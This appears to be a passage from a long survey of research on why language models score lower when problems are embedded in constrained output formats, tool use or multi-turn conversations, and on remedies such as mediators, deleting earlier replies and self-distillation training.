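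Nguyen and colleagues also report accuracy up to 32% higher than CRANE's on GSM-Symbolic. They point out that CRANE's grammar leaves out functions such as rounding, which some answers need. But the two sets of scores aren't strictly comparable. Nguyen and colleagues checked their own answers by hand because they found errors in the answer key, and they took CRANE's scores from the original paper, where a program checked the answers.

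Reddy and colleagues have the model write a free draft, then generate the JSON in a second pass with the draft in its prompt and invalid tokens blocked. Across six models and four benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 32.9% with ordinary blocking to 43.5%. Small models had the largest relative gains. For example, a model with a billion parameters rose from 15.2% to 39.0% on GSM8K.

Some of the gain comes from the extra tokens. On MATH-500, the draft raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 23 points, but by only 3.4 when both methods had the same total of 600 tokens. That comparison may understate the benefit of the two-pass method, since 300 tokens may be too few for a full draft. With a total of 900 tokens, the smallest model still gained 9.4 points.

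The second pass also turns some correct drafts into wrong answers. For the four models the researchers examined, between 73% and 84% of correct drafts on MATH-500 led to a correct final answer. The researchers don't say why the rest failed. One possible cause is that JSON requires a double backslash wherever the mathematical notation has a single one, such as at the start of every fraction and root.

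Delaying the mask is also risky. *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026) starts blocking invalid tokens only when the reasoning trace closes, so a model that runs out of tokens while still reasoning leaves an empty answer. Some models can also skip the trace, and a program that waits for the trace to end would then never apply the grammar. For those models, the method allows the first generated token to start either a trace or a constrained answer.

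### Grammars for logical formulas

Blocking can also help when another program does the reasoning. Raspanti, Ozcelebi and Holenderski (2025), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Makes Large Language Models Better Logical Parsers*, had 13 open models translate problems into formulas, which a solver then worked out. A formula that the solver couldn't run counted as wrong. The logic problems came from FOLIO, a set written by experts, and the arithmetic problems from GSM-Symbolic. These are the average accuracies over all 13 models:

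| Task | Examples in the prompt | Without blocking | With blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | None | 11% | 30% |
| Logic | Five | 24% | 32% |
| Arithmetic | None | 6% | 16% |
| Arithmetic | Five | 27% | 27% |

Without examples, ten of the models produced almost no arithmetic formulas that the solver could run, so the grammar had a lot to correct. The models learned most of the required form from five examples, and the grammar then no longer helped with arithmetic on average.

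Blocking invalid tokens made some larger models less accurate. With five examples, Qwen2.5 14B's arithmetic accuracy fell from 56% to 36%, although the share of its formulas that ran rose from 96% to 99%. The model was writing valid formulas with the wrong meaning. Raspanti and colleagues suggest that large models already follow the format well enough without blocking, so the distortion it causes outweighs the benefit.

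The grammar itself may be the cause. It allows addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, but no powers or rounding, and it limits each expression to six terms unless the model adds brackets. The solver accepts any formula with the right value, so the grammar could block a correct formula the model would otherwise have written. In *BenchCLAMP*, a 2022 benchmark for translating sentences into formal structures, blocking lowered some scores, and the researchers blamed grammars that didn't cover everything the test required.

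But Qwen2.5 7B scored 47% with the same arithmetic grammar and 46% without it, so the missing operations can't be a general obstacle. One could take the correct formulas the 14B model wrote without the grammar and count how many the grammar would have rejected. That count would show how much of the 20-point loss the missing operations explain.

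## Tool descriptions, tool calls and tool results

A solver or calculator helps only if the model gives it the right problem, and in most programs the model also decides whether to use it. Tools can change accuracy in three ways: their schemas are in the prompt even when the question doesn't need them, the model has to write a structured call to use one, and it then has to decide what the result means for the answer. BOULDER couldn't separate these effects because removing the tools from its dialogues also shortened the prompt.

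### Schemas that the question doesn't need

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite correctly identified an anemometer, the instrument that measures wind speed, when it had no tools. When it had a weather lookup tool, which couldn't answer the question, it replied that it could only provide weather information.

The example comes from Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, who wrote 500 questions in ten domains and posed each one with and without a related tool that couldn't answer it. These are the results in percent:

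| Model | Right without the tool | Right with the tool | Called the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4 | 23.4 | 7.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6 | 59.4 | 19.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 65.6 | 26.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8 | 38.0 | 76.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8 | 94.6 | 2.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6 | 100.0 | 16.0 |
| All six | 98.2 | 63.5 | 24.6 |

Each model answered only once per condition, but chance can't explain the drop. The published counts imply that 1,056 right answers became wrong when the tool was available, while only 16 wrong answers became right. The effect varied widely between models, and two of the six were almost unaffected.

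Llama's failures may come largely from needless tool calls, but Flash-Lite usually failed without calling a tool. A test of tool selection would miss failures like Flash-Lite's. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that when none of the tools is relevant, leading models still call one 19.8% of the time, and open models 37.5%. A model passes that test if it explains that the tools are irrelevant, even if it never answers the question.

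A one-sentence instruction about the tool's scope raised Flash-Lite's score from 23.4% to 64.4%, so many of its failures without the instruction were not due to missing knowledge.

Most of Paturi and colleagues' questions are about easy facts, such as the capital of Australia. The questions closest to reasoning problems are indefinite integrals, which models were given along with a tool for definite integrals. The median model answered only 37% of these correctly. This suggests that an unneeded tool can also suppress mathematical answers, but it doesn't show whether the same happens on problems with many steps.

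Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaDiana*, tested harder problems. They ran models inside harnesses, programs that manage a model's tool calls and memory, then removed the tool descriptions and related instructions. On 30 problems from the 2026 AIME, with four attempts at each, Kimi K2.6 in a harness called OpenCode went from 104 correct attempts out of 120 to 116, but the number of problems it solved at least once fell from 30 to 29. Across two models and two sets of problems, removing the descriptions raised accuracy in three of four cases with OpenCode but lowered it in three of four with another harness, ZeroClaw. Running code can help with such problems, so these figures reflect both any harm from the descriptions and the benefit of the tools.

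*OSWorld-MCP* (2025), which benchmarks models on computer tasks, suggests that even tools that are useless for a task might improve accuracy by helping the model rule out wrong approaches.

### Longer prompts

Schemas also make the prompt longer, which can itself lower accuracy. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted up to 30,000 tokens of irrelevant text or blank space between the facts of a problem and its question. On GSM8K, 30,000 tokens of blank space lowered GPT-4o's score by 7.0 points and Claude 3.5's by 6.0, but raised Gemini's by 6.2. With irrelevant essays as padding, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, yet its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%.

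Accuracy also fell when the researchers masked the padding, which kept the model from using it but left the facts just as far from the question. They concluded that length alone reduces accuracy.

Liu (2026) disputes this in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, arguing that masking creates long positional gaps that models never see in training. In Liu's main test, the model had to find a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821." With about 32,000 tokens of ordinary visible filler, Qwen2.5 1.5B was right 96% to 99% of the time. With the same filler masked, it was right about half the time. When the filler was made up of similar statements, some of them giving other codes for the river, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%.

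Finding a code takes little reasoning, but Liu also tested multiple-choice questions. About 4,000 tokens of neutral text lowered the same model's accuracy from 59.1% to 57.5%, while blank space lowered it to 36.0%. Blank space is a poor substitute for ordinary text, at least in this very small model, so some of the losses that Du and colleagues report may be larger than ordinary text would cause.

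Prompt length can't explain the results of Paturi and colleagues, who added only one tool. It could matter in a program with hundreds of tools, and Liu's results suggest that many similar tools would do more harm than the same number of unrelated ones. A tester could separate the effects by replacing the schemas with neutral text of the same length, but none of these studies did.

### The work of writing a call

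If a customer of a music venue asks for last month's receipt and then demands to speak to a person, the assistant needs two tools, one for looking up past purchases and one for reaching staff. In ordinary function calling, the model writes a structured call for each. *Natural Language Tools* (Johnson, Pain and West, 2025) instead has the model list every tool in plain language with YES or NO beside it, and a program runs the ones marked YES.

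Johnson and colleagues tested ten models on 32 messages to a customer-service or mental-health assistant, with two versions of the prompts and five runs each. A reply counted as correct only if it selected exactly the right tools. Accuracy rose from 69.1% with structured calls to 87.5% with plain language. Kimi K2 improved from 40% to 90% and Llama 4 Scout from 38% to 72%, while the other eight models gained about 12 points on average.

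The 18.4-point gain reflects more than the removal of the structured format. The plain-language prompt also told the model to think first, made it decide on every tool and left the reply to the customer for a later step. Any of these changes could help a model find a second tool it would otherwise have missed. A fairer comparison would give the structured version the same instructions.

Selecting tools also differs from solving a reasoning problem, because the model has to recognize what a message is about and match it to a list of tools. None of the tools in this test took arguments, so the model never had to work out a value. In BOULDER's question about how often trains run, a model could correctly choose a calculator and still enter 240 ÷ 12 instead of 210 ÷ 11. It could also answer correctly without the calculator. Better tool selection therefore doesn't imply an equal gain in correct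 answers.

Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, isolate the effect of the interface more carefully by rewriting the tool schemas while keeping 2,748 tasks and the available actions fixed. For example, a shop's program could offer separate tools for changing and cancelling an order, or a single tool with a field for the action. Success rates ranged from 0% to 97% depending on the schema. Merging all the functions in a domain into one tool lowered success by a median of 19 points for nine open models. For two newer commercial models, GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, each model's success rate varied by 32 points between schemas.

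Some of the schemas split one action into several dependent calls, which gives a model more chances to fail. Merging doesn't split actions this way, so the 19-point loss from merging is better evidence that a schema's structure affects performance. These tasks measure whether the model carries out the right actions, so they don't show how much the structure interferes with solving a mathematics problem.

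For that, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, tested GSM8K problems, most of them with distracting text added. They introduced the parts of tool use one at a time, with these accuracies in percent:

| Condition | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps, no tools | 85.4 | 91.4 | 90.7 |
| Function-calling style, no tools | 84.8 | 78.6 | 86.8 |
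| Calls to a tool that does nothing | 30.6 | 50.9 | 48.8 |
| Calls to a working calculator | 52.1 | 75.8 | 76.6 |

With the working calculator, the models scored 14 to 33 points lower than they did without tools. The losses were even larger on the original problems without the distracting text, at 16 to 40 points, so that text isn't the reason for them.

Zhang and colleagues attribute a loss of 28 to 54 points to the calling procedure and a gain of 21 to 28 points to real calculation. Both figures are probably too high, because a tool that does nothing can cause failures of its own when the model asks for a result and never gets it. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026), four of six models kept calling tools that always returned "no information" until they ran out of calls. This happened in 17% to 68% of their attempts at questions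 about tables. The net loss with the working calculator isn't inflated in this way.

In 58% to 70% of the Qwen models' wrong answers with the calculator, the model had made too few successful calculations to finish the problem. The models may have stopped writing out their steps without passing all of them to the calculator. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several texts, tools lowered accuracy by only 0.6 to 2.5 points.

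### What the model does with a result

Suppose a student asks for the smallest value of x + 1/x when x is positive. A model without tools might notice that the expression equals (√x − 1/√x)² + 2. A square can't be negative, so the minimum is 2, reached at x = 1. A model that can run code might try thousands of values, see that the smallest result is 2 and stop. Both answers are right, but the second model hasn't ruled out a smaller result at a value it didn't try.

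Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, looked for this behaviour in seven models. Their benchmark, PYMATH, consists of competition problems for which a language model judged Python code to be useful but not enough. They tested each model on 1,000 of the problems, with and without the ability to run code, and used four measures:

- Final-answer accuracy is the share of problems with the right answer.
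- Win rate is how often GPT-5, acting as a judge, preferred one version's solution over the other's because it had fewer errors. The errors could be in logic, assumptions, strategy or calculation.
- Miss rate is the share of steps in a reference solution that the model's solution left out.
- Step accuracy comes from a smaller model trained on about 800,000 labelled steps of mathematics, which scores each step of a solution.

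The last three measures cover only problems with a correct final answer. The averages over the seven models were:

| Measure | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Final-answer accuracy | 37.8% | 43.3% |
| Win rate | 52.4% | 47.6% |
| Miss rate | 46.2% | 48.8% |
| Step accuracy | 76.7% | 71.1% |

On average, models with code gave more right answers and weaker explanations, but these two results come mostly from different models. OpenAI's o4-mini gained 19.3 points in accuracy and Claude Opus 4 gained 12.5. The judge preferred the solutions these two wrote with code, although both models did worse on the other two measures of reasoning. The other five models gained only 1.3 points on average, and the judge preferred their solutions without code about 55% of the time.

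For most models, the reasoning scores also fell as the number of calls rose from 0–3 to 12 or more. The researchers see this as a sign that heavy use of code replaces reasoning. But harder problems probably require more calls and may also lead to weaker explanations. The win rate partly controls for this by comparing two solutions to the same problem, but a model may also make more calls when its reasoning is going badly.

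The judges are reliable enough to show a tendency but not to measure it precisely. GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the seven models. The miss rate penalizes valid solutions that take a different route from the reference, and solutions using code may do this more often. The step scorer gave GPT-4.1-mini 93.0% and the much stronger GPT-5 only 57.5%, and Fatahi Bayat and colleagues acknowledge that such scorers have trouble with long, complex reasoning. They also read the ten most suspicious correct solutions from each model and confirmed the problem in 54.3%. They chose these solutions because all the automatic measures had flagged them, so the problem is probably less common in ordinary solutions.

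The missing steps matter more to a student who wants a proof than to a shopkeeper who needs a correct total. A benchmark that scores only final answers, such as GSM8K, would show the code as a pure improvement.

Models can also rely too little on a tool. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) examined errors by four models on four sets of difficult problems. For every model on every set, at least 15% of the errors were cases where the tool returned a correct result but the model kept to its own wrong reasoning. Zhang and colleagues tested a calculator that returned the correct final answer whatever the model entered. With it, GPT-4.1-mini scored 82.2%, below the 90.7% it reached without tools.

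### When the isolated score is too low

Tools can also raise accuracy far above the isolated score. On *MathConstraint* (2026), a set of 329 combinatorial problems, Claude 4.6 Sonnet solved 18.5% without tools and 70.5% when it could run Python, a gap of −52 points. These problems can require searching through a huge number of arrangements, which a program does much faster than a model writing out each attempt. Access to Python also changed the ranking of the models, so their scores without tools would have been a poor guide to which model to use with Python.

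Modrzejewski and Radzikowski show how much the benefit depends on the tool. They gave six open models tools in five domains, along with a control condition in which the tools always answered "no information". Averaging their published scores gives these accuracies:

| Domain | Reasoning without tools | Tools with no information | Working tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | 53.2% | 44.0% | 92.2% |
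| Graphs | 88.0% | 74.8% | 93.5% |
| Music | 42.8% | 41.7% | 54.8% |
| Tables | 70.3% | 44.7% | 53.0% |
| Mathematics | 77.3% | 64.8% | 67.7% |

For molecules and graphs (networks of connected points), a tool could answer the whole question, such as how many atoms other than hydrogen a molecule has. For tables and mathematics, the tools could only look up values, calculate or solve equations, and the model still had to plan the solution. Accuracy on these table and mathematics questions was 10 to 17 points lower with tools than without. The music tools counted bars almost perfectly but identified the key correctly only 63% of the time, and they made the models less accurate on questions about the key.

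The researchers also posed every question in five wordings, none of which mentioned tools. For each pair of models, they measured how much the difference in accuracy varied across the wordings. For questions about molecules, the median variation was 17 points when the models had tools, which could turn a 10-point lead into a 7-point deficit. It was 2 points when the prompt already contained the tool's result.

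The wording mattered because it affected whether models called the tool. Qwen3 8B called a tool to count a molecule's atoms under four wordings and was right each time. Under the fifth, which showed the molecule before the question, it counted the atoms itself and got the wrong answer. With tools, the wording changed which model scored higher on molecules in four of the 15 pairs of models, with leads of more than 5 points in each direction. This happened in no pair without tools. For models like these, the gap between isolated and tool-assisted scores also depends on the wording, so a test with only one wording can mislead.

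Much of this instability came from the researchers' interface, in which models wrote their calls as lines of plain text. When three of the models used their native function-calling format instead, they called a tool for every molecule question, and the extra sensitivity to wording was no longer detectable. Products that use the native format may therefore be more stable. But even with the native format, Mistral Small called tools in 28% to 90% of its attempts on tables, depending on the wording.

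### One model with tools on and off

Training can change whether tools help. In *PRIOR*, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model, to answer questions about images using a tool that enlarges part of the image and another that runs code. The first version was trained on 2,000 examples, most of which contained at least four tool calls with little reasoning before each. The second was trained on 320 of these examples, mainly the ones with the most reasoning before each call, repeated more often to make up for the smaller number. Both versions then went through the same further training, which rewarded only correct final answers.

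The researchers gave each version the same 6,431 questions with tools on and off:

| Training examples | Tools off | Tools on | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 | 68.90% | 66.24% | 2.66 |
| 320, with more reasoning before calls | 68.57% | 69.75% | −1.18 |

Without tools, the two versions are nearly equal. With tools, the first gets about 171 more questions wrong than without them, and the second gets about 76 more right. The direction is the same on all five source benchmarks. The paper doesn't report how many answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right, so McNemar's test can't be run, and the smaller difference is less certain than the larger one.

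In samples of the tool use graded by a language model, the second version handled results better. On one benchmark, it used its code's output correctly 71.3% of the time, compared with 41.9% for the first version. The versions also differed in what they used code to calculate. In one example, the first version divided by the revenue from 4G phones, 540, instead of total revenue. The second added up the revenue from all four generations of phones and correctly divided by 815.

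Before the final stage of training, the first version called its tools on about half the questions, and having them available lowered its accuracy by 20 points. After that stage, it called them on only 5.4% of questions, or about 346. Those calls alone could explain the net loss of 171 correct answers only if about half of them turned a right answer into a wrong one. Some of the loss may instead come from questions where the model called no tool, as with the weather tool and the anemometer.

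## Whether the ability is missing or only goes unused

Hu and colleagues' two image-question models were equally accurate without tools, but with tools one became less accurate and the other more accurate. Results like this suggest that embedding a problem can hide an ability without removing it. If a model solves a problem in isolation, fails on it in a conversation, then succeeds once someone restates the conversation or gives the model a little training, it could presumably do the arithmetic or write the query all along. *Found in Conversation* calls the gap "behavioral rather than capability-bound".

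The first step of this argument is fairly safe, unless the test questions leaked. The other two are less safe, because restating a problem may make it easier and training may add a skill that the model lacked. A model has the ability to solve a problem if some ordinary way of posing it reliably gets the right answer, and it uses that ability in a conversation if it gets the right answer there. But a conversation may also require other skills, such as working out which of the user's statements still apply, and a model could lack those.

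### Restating the conversation

Laban and colleagues tried two ways of restating a problem that the user had revealed in shards. In the first, the user adds a final message that repeats all the shards. In the second, every message repeats the earlier shards and adds a new one. These are the average accuracies on code, database, actions and mathematics tasks:

| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
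| Isolated | 86.8% | 93.0% |
| Shards in one message | 84.4% | 90.9% |
| Shards over several turns | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| Restated once at the end | 66.5% | 76.6% |
| Restated at every turn | 61.8% | 65.3% |

The final restatement closed 44% of the gap for GPT-4o-mini and 52% for GPT-4o. Restating at every turn closed 31% for GPT-4o-mini and 18% for GPT-4o. Only restating at every turn would work in a real product, because there is no way to tell in advance which message will be the user's last.

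Restating the problem did not make it much easier in this experiment, because repeating the user's messages takes no judgement. If the user had suggested two bags of onions and then withdrawn the idea, whoever wrote "four bags" in the restatement would already have done the part that models get wrong. However, the final restatement gives the model one more attempt, and the best attempt counts, so some of the recovery may come from the extra try.

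The recovery is also incomplete. After the final restatement, the latest message contains every requirement, yet GPT-4o scores 14 points lower than when that list is the whole prompt. Only conversations it has already failed reach this point, so they include the hardest problems, but difficulty explains only part of the shortfall. GPT-4o failed about 41 conversations in 100 and solved 17 or 18 of them (43%) after the restatement. Even if those 41 included every problem it fails when the list is the whole prompt, it should have solved about 32 of them (78%) from the list alone, so something earlier in the conversation was still lowering its score.

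### Deleting the model's own replies

The most likely cause is the model's own earlier replies. In *MAIGO*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5 7B answer the last message of each conversation twice, once with the full history and once with all of its earlier replies deleted but the user's messages unchanged.

| Task | With earlier replies | Without them | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
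| Actions | 16.8% | 54.5% | 37.7 |
| Mathematics | 60.2% | 78.0% | 17.8 |
| Code | 74.4% | 79.9% | 5.5 |
| Database | 38.2% | 43.2% | 5.0 |

This is a cleaner test than restating because it adds no new wording and no extra attempt. The mathematics result is the most convincing because it covers 1,319 problems, too many for chance to explain the gain. It shows that the model could often collect the facts from scattered messages when its own guesses were removed.

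The gain on actions is harder to interpret. The final list of function calls has to be complete, and deleting the earlier calls also removes any reason for the model to leave them out. On database tasks, the model stayed well below its isolated score of 61.2%, so its earlier replies explain only a small part of the gap.

Laban and colleagues give users advice with much the same effect. They suggest that when a conversation goes wrong, the user ask the model to consolidate everything the user has said, then paste the result into a new chat.

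### A mediator that rewrites the request

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* turns this advice into a system. Its argument begins by splitting success into two parts, working out what the user wants and then doing it:

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C).

Here C is the conversation, R is a reply, and the sum runs over the possible intentions I. Suppose a model identifies the right request 60% of the time and, when it does, solves it 95% of the time. If a misread request never leads to a right answer, the model's accuracy is 0.60 × 0.95 = 57%. The researchers argue that conversation makes models worse at identifying the request but has little effect on how often they solve it once they have identified it.

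They add a mediator, a language model that reads the conversation and writes one complete request in the user's voice. The assistant sees only this request. To guide the mediator, another language model compares failed conversations with their isolated versions, using five problems per task, and writes a short list of rules. These are the average accuracies on the same four kinds of task:

| Model | Isolated | Conversation | With mediator | Share of gap closed |
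|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9% | 53.6% | 73.9% | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1% | 48.5% | 72.6% | 57% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, thinking mode | 94.7% | 60.8% | 81.9% | 62% |

The mediator closed 74% to 92% of the gap on actions, but only 32% to 47% on database tasks. Other ways of condensing a conversation helped much less. GPT-4o-mini's average rose from 53.6% to only 54.7% with an ordinary summary and to only 56.5% with Mem0, a program that stores and retrieves facts from earlier messages.

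The results are better evidence that the mediator works than that the theory behind it is right. The researchers argue that larger models and more training can't solve the problem, because users leave out information the model would need. In this benchmark, however, the user has supplied every fact by the last turn, and the researchers write that the model usually has the facts. They also attribute the mismatch to individual habits of expression, but the benchmark has only one type of simulated user. One of the mediator's published rules is to take values only from the user and ignore the assistant's replies. That would help with any user, and Zheng and colleagues did much the same thing by deleting the replies.

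The mediator needs an extra model call before each reply, with the whole conversation so far as input. The short rules add few tokens, whereas putting the example conversations in the mediator's prompt took 3.6 times as many tokens for similar accuracy. Someone also has to collect the failed conversations and their successful versions. And since the assistant never sees the original messages, it can't correct a fact that the mediator gets wrong.

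If an assistant's performance recovers when a mediator rewrites the request, this shows that the assistant can carry out a clear request. Unless the same model did the rewriting, it doesn't show that one model can both clarify a request and carry it out.

### Training a model on its own isolated answers

Training offers another test. If a model can learn to handle conversations from its own answers to isolated problems, with no better model to copy, it already had the knowledge needed to solve the problems.

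*Found in Conversation* does this in two stages. In the first, the model learns from example conversations to wait or ask while facts are missing, and to answer after the last message. Nearly all the final answers in these examples are its own correct answers to the shards in one message. The second stage repeats four steps:

1. The model in training goes through a conversation and writes its own replies.
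2. A frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, answers the same problem with all the shards in one message.
3. At each token of that answer, both models give probabilities for the next token. The teacher bases its probabilities on the single message, and the model in training bases its own on the conversation.
4. Training adjusts the second set of probabilities to bring it closer to the first.

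The measure of distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With p for the teacher's probabilities, q for the other model's and m for the average of the two, it is

D = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m).

The correct answer to the snowball problem is 5 hours, but forgetting the melting gives 3. If the teacher assigns probabilities of 0.9 to "5" and 0.1 to "3", while the model in the conversation has already output 3 and assigns them 0.4 and 0.6, the divergence is about 0.15. It falls to zero when both assign the same probabilities.

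The researchers trained five models on grade-school mathematics and tested them on other problems of the same kind. The first column of scores is for the shards in one message, before training:

| Model | One message | Conversation, before | Conversation, after | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.2% | 39.2% | 60.4% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5% | 44.7% | 71.7% | 100% |
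| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.0% | 58.9% | 78.7% | 76% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 82.2% | 54.4% | 77.1% | 82% |
| Phi-4 14B | 89.4% | 61.2% | 82.4% | 75% |

The models became better at handling the conversation, not at mathematics. Llama 3.1 8B's score on single messages hardly changed, and the other four models lost between 1.4 and 7.6 points. Llama 3.2 3B recovered fully in conversation but had the largest loss on single messages. For Llama 3.1 8B, learning when to wait raised accuracy in conversation from 44.7% to 55.6%, and the second stage raised it to 71.7%. When the second stage used prepared replies instead of the model's own, accuracy reached only 60.0%, which again suggests that the model's own earlier text causes a large part of the difficulty.

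GPT-4o-mini wrote the waiting replies in the first stage, so Llama 3.1 8B might have learned from them. But Llama still reached 70.1% when it wrote the replies itself.

The researchers also counted conversations in which a model had all the facts but didn't attempt an answer. Before training, this happened in 22.2% of Llama 3.1 8B's conversations, about 40% of its failures, and in 5.0% of Qwen2.5 7B's. After training, no model did it in more than 3.3% of conversations. Part of the original gap therefore came from not answering at all, which fits the idea of an unused ability well but has little to do with reasoning.

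Instructions worked less well than training. The researchers tried two prompts that told the models to wait for all the facts, and two checks in which a language model decided at each turn whether to attempt an answer. In 15 of the 20 combinations of model and method, the model scored lower than it did in conversation without the method. One prompt lowered Llama 3.1 8B from 44.7% to 31.3%, and the best result was a gain of 7 points for Phi-4. This weakens any comparison with a person who could do better by trying. The models could do the mathematics, but most of them could not reliably follow an instruction to wait until they had the whole problem, and training supplied that skill.

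Zheng and colleagues use a related method but also train the model on the replies before its final answer. For these earlier replies, the teacher is a slowly updated copy of the model that is given the user's messages so far but none of the model's own replies. For the final answer, it is given all the user's messages and the complete original problem. Training makes the model more likely to reply as it would have without its earlier text in view. Qwen2.5 7B's average over four kinds of task rose from 52.8% to 66.1%, while its isolated average slipped from 79.3% to 78.6%, so training closed half the original gap between the two. Without the training on earlier replies, the average reached only 61.6%.

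Intent-OPSD, which Chen and colleagues developed alongside Intent-Eval, trains models to handle users who change their minds. A frozen copy of the model acts as the teacher and receives the complete problem, updated to reflect the user's decision. If the user rejects a change from four bags to two, for example, the teacher's version has four. The model in training receives the whole dialogue and writes an answer, and the method compares the two models' probabilities at each token of that answer. Average accuracy across four models and four kinds of dialogue rose from 40.31% to 51.12%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's correct answers achieved about two thirds of this gain.

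Models still struggled with rejected changes. Accuracy after a rejection rose from 31.5% to 38.6%, slightly less than with ordinary fine-tuning, and Qwen3 8B's mathematics score in these dialogues fell from 37.9% to 23.3%. Code scores rose by only 2 points on average. This happened even though Chen and colleagues trained each model only on problems that the teacher had solved in a single message, in both the original and the changed form. Evidently, a model that can solve a set of problems may still gain little from this kind of training.

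For Qwen2.5 7B on grade-school mathematics, which all three studies include, *Found in Conversation* closed about three quarters of the gap, Zheng and colleagues about two thirds, and Chen and colleagues about one third in dialogues without changes. Part of this variation probably comes from scoring, since *Found in Conversation* gives credit for a right answer at any turn, whereas Intent-Eval scores only the last reply. The evidence that training can remove most of the gap therefore comes mainly from one kind of problem and one scoring rule.

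Recovery on other tasks can also overstate how much ability a model had before. After a little further training on actions, Phi-4's score in conversation rose from 29.9% to 89.0%. It had scored 67.3% with everything in one message before that training, so the gain can't all be recovered ability. The researchers explain that the original model often broke the strict format for function calls, and that the training fixed this.

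### Answering before reasoning

A longer prompt can undo a useful instruction, as a question about washing a car shows. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 100 metres away. Should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be there. In an earlier experiment, Heejin Jo found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 got this wrong in all 20 attempts without instructions. It answered correctly in 17 of 20 with a ten-line prompt that told it to go through the situation, task, action and result.

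Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, then tested the same four steps on Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the ten-line prompt, the model was right in all 100 attempts. The prompt of InterviewMate, a product that coaches people for job interviews, has more than 60 lines, including rules about style, numbers and length. With the four steps inside that prompt, the model was right in none of 20 attempts with one user profile and in six of 20 with another.

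Jo thinks instructions such as "Lead with specifics" are to blame because they make the model state its conclusion before it has reasoned. In a separate trial, the model began one reply with "Short answer: Walk." It then worked through the four steps, noted that the car had to be at the car wash, and ended by telling the user to drive.

That reply clearly shows an ability going unused, but it isn't typical. With the profile that scored zero, none of the 20 replies mentioned at any point that the car had to be there. The production prompt also asks for 30 to 60 words and casts the model as a job candidate answering an interview question, and either could have crowded out the reasoning. "Lead with specifics, not generalities" could also be just a request for concrete details. Jo didn't test the instructions separately, and the study covers one question and one model with thinking mode off.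 It also has no run of Sonnet 4.6 without instructions, so it doesn't show how much the ten lines helped that model.

Still, models also answered before reasoning in BOULDER's hotel-bill errors, in GPT-3.5's JSON-mode replies and in many sharded conversations, so answering first may be a shared cause of these different failures.

The remedy depends on why the model answers early. If it has all the facts, a thinking mode or a reasoning field before the answer can make it work through the steps first. Neither can supply a fact that the user hasn't mentioned yet, which may be why the performance of o3 and DeepSeek-R1 dropped as much in sharded conversations as that of models without a thinking mode. In those conversations, the model has to wait for the missing facts or discard its first answer once it has them.

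### Choosing a system

Someone choosing a system can fairly object that this distinction doesn't matter, because an unused ability doesn't help the person who gets the wrong answer. A job candidate using InterviewMate would not benefit from Sonnet 4.6's perfect record with a shorter prompt. Most buyers also can't retrain a commercial model, and the instructions they could add often made things worse. The accuracy that matters to them is what they measure with their own prompt, tools and kind of conversation. Jo likewise recommends testing a reasoning method inside the prompt where it will run.

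The right fix for a developer depends on whether the model lacks the ability or fails to use it. If the model also fails a problem in isolation, the developer needs a better model or a tool. If it fails only in conversation, deleting its old replies or rewriting the request may recover much of the lost performance, with some extra computing.

A buyer who can add such a remedy should compare complete systems, with the remedy included. In the mediator experiment, GPT-5.2 beat the older and smaller GPT-4o-mini by about 4 points in isolation. But in conversation, GPT-4o-mini scored 73.9% with the mediator, while GPT-5.2 scored 48.5% without it.

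## How far the gaps carry over to other models, tasks and domains

A buyer who reads that models lose 36 points in one kind of dialogue may want to know whether they also lose accuracy in another kind, whether they lose about as much, and whether the best model in isolation is still the best there. Gaps may appear in every setting but vary greatly in size, and even a large gap doesn't affect the choice between models if they all lose the same amount.

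### When a gap changes the ranking

A gap reverses the order of two models only if the leader's extra loss exceeds its lead. In Intent-Eval, the benchmark in which Chen and colleagues reveal tasks in pieces, some models keep their order and others swap. Adding up its published scores gives the eight models overall gaps of 30 to 40 points. Six of them score between 93.0% and 98.3% in isolation, close enough for the differences in their gaps to reorder them. GPT-5.6 Luna has the smallest gap and rises from sixth place to first. But it solved only eight more of the 414 tasks in dialogue than the model in fourth place, so another run could easily produce a different winner. DeepSeek V4 Flash's fall from second to sixth, 30 tasks behind Luna, is harder to attribute to chance.

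On the code tasks alone, the gaps vary much more, from 0 to 32 points, but the models' ranking hardly changes. Only Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, one point apart in isolation, swap places. The models that do best in isolation also tend to lose the fewest points in dialogue, so their lead mostly widens. On function calls, the two models that tie for first in isolation come sixth and joint last in dialogue, but this reversal is less informative because there are doubts about how the benchmark scores these tasks.

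### Coding with feedback from a user

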